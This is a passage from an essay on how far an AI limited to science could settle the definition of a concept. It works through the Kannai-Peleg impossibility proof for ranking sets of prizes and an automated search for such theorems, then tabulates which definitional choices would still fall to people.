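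- *Independence.* If one set is better than another, adding the same new prize to both doesn't reverse the order.

Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that no ranking meets both requirements once there are six prizes. Call the prizes 1 to 6, from best to worst:

1. Any set is exactly as good as the set of just its best and worst members. Take {1, 2, 3}. By dominance, {2, 3} is better than {3}, so by independence {1, 2, 3} is at least as good as {1, 3}. Likewise {1, 2} is worse than {1}, so {1, 2, 3} is at most as good as {1, 3}. The same argument works for larger sets.
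2. Suppose {3} were better than {2, 5}. Adding 6 to both makes {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. By step 1, {3, 4, 5, 6} is then at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, which contradicts dominance.
3. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}, and therefore better than {4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}.
4. By step 1, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is then at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}, which also contradicts dominance.

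Geist and Endriss proved that for requirements written in a certain logical form, any impossibility for a small number of prizes extends to all larger numbers. Their program could therefore search about a million combinations of requirements with up to eight prizes. It found 84 impossibility theorems, none of which includes an unnecessary requirement. One theorem shows that a set of requirements specialists had published as consistent is inconsistent. The search used no information about why anyone would want dominance. But people wrote all 20 requirements, and they still have to decide which to give up.

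That leaves choosing the definition:

| If the choice depends on | A science-only AI could | People would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Nature or mathematics | Probably choose by itself | Say which phenomenon they are asking about |
| A purpose or convention | Choose once it has the exact statement | Write the statement |
| Verdicts on particular cases | Find the cases that matter and work out what each answer implies | Give the verdicts |
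| A confused concept | Prove that the stated requirements conflict, if they do | Decide what to ask for instead |

Kreisel's squeezing argument about logical validity divides in the same way. The AI would prove the completeness theorem, and people would judge the two informal premises.

The hardest case for this arrangement is a concept that seems natural but isn't. An AI that looked for the most natural notion of agency might return one that fits bacteria, thermostats and companies well but leaves out whatever made people want to protect human agency. A reviewer would have to ask about a brainwashed person to notice the omission, and the AI would have no particular reason to suggest that example.
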